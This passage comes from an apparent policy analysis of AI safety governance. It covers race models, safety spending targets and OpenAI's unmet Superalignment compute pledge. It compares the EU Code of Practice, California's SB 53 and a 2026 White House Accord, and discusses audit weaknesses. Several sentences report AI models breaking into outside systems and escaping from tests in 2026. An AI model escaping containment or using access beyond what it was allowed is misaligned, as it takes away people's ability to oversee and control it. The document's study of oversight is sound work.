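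Safeguards that add risk are another problem for an O-ring function, in which more of either input always helps. Economists can model part of this problem. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would rely on others' efforts least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that this kind of free riding can make a system with more backups less reliable. Neither result covers a safeguard that itself starts an accident, such as the wrongly wired alarm at Volk Field. A modeller would have to add that danger separately and estimate its size.

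Nobody has measured q for an AI developer, and this is the most serious gap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes organizational vulnerability in a formula for catastrophic risk, but describes the function as a placeholder and doesn't estimate it. Accident records would not be enough to estimate q, because a company with m = 0.9 and q = 0.5 has the same chance of preventing an accident as one with m = 0.5 and q = 0.9, although the first needs better management and the second needs better equipment. If a modeller estimated q from accidents alone, it would only be a label for whatever spending did not explain.

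*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard rate. The models already lack this number, which is simpler than the effect of organization. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the paper's scenario assumes, no rule can meet both the paper's ceiling on monthly risk and its 12-month limit on delay. Disorganized laboratories could easily cause a shortfall of that size, but there is no data on whether they do.

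### Which published conclusions survive

Conclusions about the direction of an effect mostly survive, while those about its size mostly do not.

| Published conclusion | What happens when organization is added |
|---|---|
| Less enmity makes a race safer (Armstrong and colleagues) | Survives in every altered race above |
| More teams make a race more dangerous when nobody knows any team's capability (Armstrong and colleagues) | Survives in every altered race above |
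| A race is safest when nobody knows any team's capability (Armstrong and colleagues) | Survives if all teams have the same fixed q. It also survives in the s² race with e = μ = 1, where two teams that know their own capabilities face a 78 percent risk instead of zero |
| Cheaper compute makes disaster more likely if safety gets harder fast enough as performance improves (Jensen and colleagues) | Survives a ceiling that is the same for every developer |
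| A large enough subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants (Jensen and colleagues) | Fails if money cannot raise the ceiling |
| Society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk (Jones) | Fails, since the best budget can be zero until developers reorganize |
| A common rule on pace is much safer than racing (Gan) | The ranking survives, but the benefit can shrink by more than half |
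| Firms may keep racing even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can (Fudenberg and Koh) | Survives, because it does not depend on what safety spending achieves |

The effect of limiting compute is harder to judge. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources lower the risk until there are so many firms that AGI does them more harm than good, and raise it after that. Bad organization makes AGI more dangerous, so firms would probably reach that point with fewer competitors. A limit on compute that would raise the risk among three well-run firms might then lower it among three badly run ones.

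## Spending targets and organizational requirements in AI policy

Governments can set targets for how much AI developers spend on safety, which treат safety as an input, or impose organizational requirements, which treat it as a property of the whole company. Outsiders must be able to check compliance with either kind of rule, and companies can find ways to satisfy either on paper.

### The case for a spending target

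The best-known target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), an article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. They called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. The share of publications is an imperfect proxy for the share of spending, but reliable spending figures are scarce.

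Budgets are easy to measure, so a regulator can compare rival companies by the fraction they spend on safety. Two governments that distrust each other could make the same comparison without reading each company's internal rules. A target that binds every company also eases the main worry in the race models, which is that a careful developer will lose ground to its competitors.

A fixed share can also protect safety work from competing demands within the company. Safety researchers need the same chips as product teams, and a product with a launch date usually takes priority. A binding minimum would have made it harder for NASA to move money from the space shuttle to the space station.

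It is less clear why the share should be a third. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted safety funding to be comparable to capabilities funding, which is a reasonable rule of thumb but not an estimate of how much risk the money would remove. Their article also calls for incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made a similar promise voluntarily. In July 2023, it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by that date, over four years.

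The team lasted less than a year. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its compute never came close to the promised 20 percent. In 2026, according to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

It is hard to say exactly how far OpenAI fell short because the pledge was vague. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that the company never settled whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its supply then doubled every year, it would have a total of 1,500 units over four years.

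| Meaning of the pledge | Compute for safety over four years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's supply | 300 units | 20% |
| 20% of the original supply, every year | 80 units | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original supply, every year | 20 units | 1.3% |

The most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge gives safety 15 times as much compute as the least generous. Even under the least generous reading, the team would have received 5 percent in its first year, well above the share in the *New Yorker*'s account. But OpenAI could have replied that it planned to supply most of the compute later, and nobody could have proved otherwise before 2027. In a 2024 letter to US senators, the company also described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general, not to one team.

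The age of the hardware matters too. Suppose half of a company's chips are old and half are new, and the new ones are four times as fast. A safety team that receives a fifth of the chips, all of them old, has only 8 percent of the computing power.

A law could avoid these problems by defining the target as a share of each year's computing power, specifying which work qualifies, and requiring quarterly reports. Such a law would have exposed OpenAI's shortfall within months. The hardest part is defining which work qualifies.

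### Why the label "safety" is hard to audit

Many methods that make AI models safer also make them better products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, partly to make AI do what people intend, but it also made chatbots helpful enough to sell. An auditor could therefore defend counting all of its cost as safety spending, or none of it.

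The same is true of work to stop an AI agent from deleting a customer's files. The customer wants this as much as any regulator does, so the company would probably pay for it without a spending target.

Test scores don't separate the two kinds of work either. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. Scores on many of the benchmarks rose with capability, so a company could appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model.

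Companies can easily meet a spending target by relabeling existing work as safety. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on AI research and counts $1 billion of it as safety. To raise safety's share to a third without cutting other research, it would have to spend another $3.5 billion on safety. Or it could relabel about $2.3 billion of its existing work on reliability and customer protection as safety, without spending more or changing any of the work.

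Firms do relabel expenses to meet spending targets. China gave large tax cuts to companies whose research spending passed a set share of their sales. Chen, Liu and colleagues estimated in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021) that relabeled expenses made up about 24 percent of the research spending firms reported. The policy also led to some real research, so a target that companies partly evade can still achieve something. But auditors can verify "research" more easily than "safety", because they don't have to determine what the research is for.

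A regulator could count only work with no commercial value toward a spending target. That would make it harder for companies to relabel commercial work as safety spending, but it would exclude some of the most useful safety work and reward companies for research that never reaches a product. It would also give no credit for precautions that cost almost nothing, such as checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet.

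### What the organizational rules require

Three recent texts take the other approach. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, places most of its duties on developers that have trained a very large model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

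The newest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
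2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Specific people oversee, manage, monitor and check risks | The company publishes its own safety framework, including how it governs itself | An internal team and a board committee |
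| Resources | Enough staff, money, information and compute for those people | No set level | No set level |
| Incident reports | To regulators within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | To the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Internal teams and auditors report to the board committee |
| People who raise concerns | No retaliation, and a yearly reminder of their protections | Legal protection for safety staff, and an anonymous channel at large developers | Not among the four layers |
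| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with some exceptions | No compulsory audit | An external auditor |
| Penalties | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

The Code is the closest of the three to Leveson's idea of a safety control structure. For example, the executive who monitors risk can't also run research or product development. The Code also treats money as one of several resources that the responsible people need and sets no percentage. Setting no percentage avoids the labeling problem, but a regulator then has to judge what is "enough", and a company can always argue that it already has enough.

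Under the Code, companies should also have a healthy *risk culture*, meaning habits that lead people to notice and discuss danger. The signs it lists include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act in some other way, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since August 2026.

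SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined for breaking it. This lets the state hold a company to specific promises without writing them itself, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little. The fines are small for companies this large. The maximum is $1 million per violation, while the maximum European fine for a developer with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million.

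SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident also excludes many near misses. It includes a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. An airline regulator with the same rule would hear about crashes but not near collisions. The models that entered real companies' systems during tests in 2026 hurt nobody, so most of those incidents probably fell outside this part of SB 53's definition.

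### The Accord so far

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Gan points out that the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results or limit how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model it wouldn't slow the race, even if the four layers were compulsory.

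The original text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

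An outsider could easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the hiring is the least informative part of the plan. Companies can hire auditors a month before they must have any standards for the auditors to apply, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The commitment to a first board review is also weaker than the others, since the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

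The Accord can still be useful despite these limitations. The companies had two months' notice of a new kind of audit, and having auditors help design the standards may be sensible. But each company will choose its own auditor and write its own internal standards, so a finding that the controls work could mean very different things at different companies.

### When audits turn into paperwork

Audits are useful mainly because they can examine the mechanisms that prevent accidents. An auditor can ask for information that a spending figure doesn't contain, such as who would notice an open internet connection, whom that person would tell and who could stop the test.

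But an auditor can also check that the right documents exist without checking that the work was done. In September 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers and cut off most of the gas supply to the state of Victoria. Andrew Hopkins, whose criticism of Perrow appears earlier, examined the disaster in *Lessons from Longford* (2000). Esso had an elaborate safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling dangers. About six months before the explosion, auditors judged that the system was working well. Yet Esso had never carried out a planned systematic study of the hazards in the part of the plant where the explosion happened, and the auditors didn't bring this to senior managers' attention.

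One disaster can't show how often audits fail. Lynda Robson and colleagues reviewed the wider research in *The effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (2007). Most results were favorable, and some workplaces reported fewer injuries after adopting such systems. But the studies were too few and too weak for the reviewers to recommend for or against the systems.

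The evidence for inspections is better. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection, and *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared them with similar firms that weren't chosen. It found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. These inspectors worked for the government, looked at the workplace itself and could impose fines, whereas the Accord's auditors will have no power to fine anyone.

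It also matters who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire their own auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported that a plant met the legal limit when it didn't. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

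For AI, this would mean that someone other than the developer chose and paid the auditor. It would probably help, but less reliably than in Gujarat, where a second inspector could check a reading by measuring smoke from the same chimney. Two competent auditors could honestly disagree about whether a company listens to its safety staff.

### What a regulator could measure

A regulator could measure how a company responds when something goes wrong, rather than relying only on its spending or written policies. For each near miss or internal warning, the company could record who raised it, who decided what to do and how long the correction took. According to a *New York Times* investigation that Basu mentions, OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. With such records, a regulator could have asked about those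 warnings at the time.

The bonuses that led workers to hide minor incidents show why the number of warnings would be a bad target. The share of warnings that a company resolves has the same weakness. If staff at one developer report 200 problems in a year and the company fixes 180, while staff at another report 20 and the company fixes 18, both companies have fixed 90 percent.

A drill could help tell the two companies apart. An auditor could secretly plant 20 harmless faults, such as a test with the wrong network settings, and count how many the staff report. If staff at the first company report 16 and staff at the second report 4, they probably report about 80 and 20 percent of real problems too. The first company would then have about 250 real problems, with 70 unfixed, and the second about 100, with 82 unfixed.

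These estimates are rough. With only 20 planted faults, a company whose staff report 4 could have a true reporting rate from about 6 to 44 percent. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, and a company could learn to recognize them. But a surprise drill would be harder to prepare for than an audit of documents, and it would test whether warnings get passed along within the company.

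The power to stop a launch should also be examined. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that let a safety committee of its nonprofit parent halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, argues that the commitments cover the kinds of decisions OpenAI faced when its models escaped from a test, such as how closely to supervise them and how soon to resume training.

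Formal authority to stop work is easy to verify but may have little effect in practice, since NASA also said that any employee could stop an operation. A regulator could ask a company to list every attempt in the past year to delay a test or release, what it cost the company, who overruled it, and what happened to the career of the person who made it. A company with no such cases might have had no reason to stop, or its staff might have learned not to ask. Interviews with staff could help show which, as long as managers didn't choose who spoke.

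Spending figures would still be useful alongside this evidence, especially for comparing a company with its own past. If a developer's safety team loses half its compute in a year while the company's total compute doubles, differences in how companies define "safety" can't explain the change. The regulator would have good reason to ask who made the decision and which work stopped.
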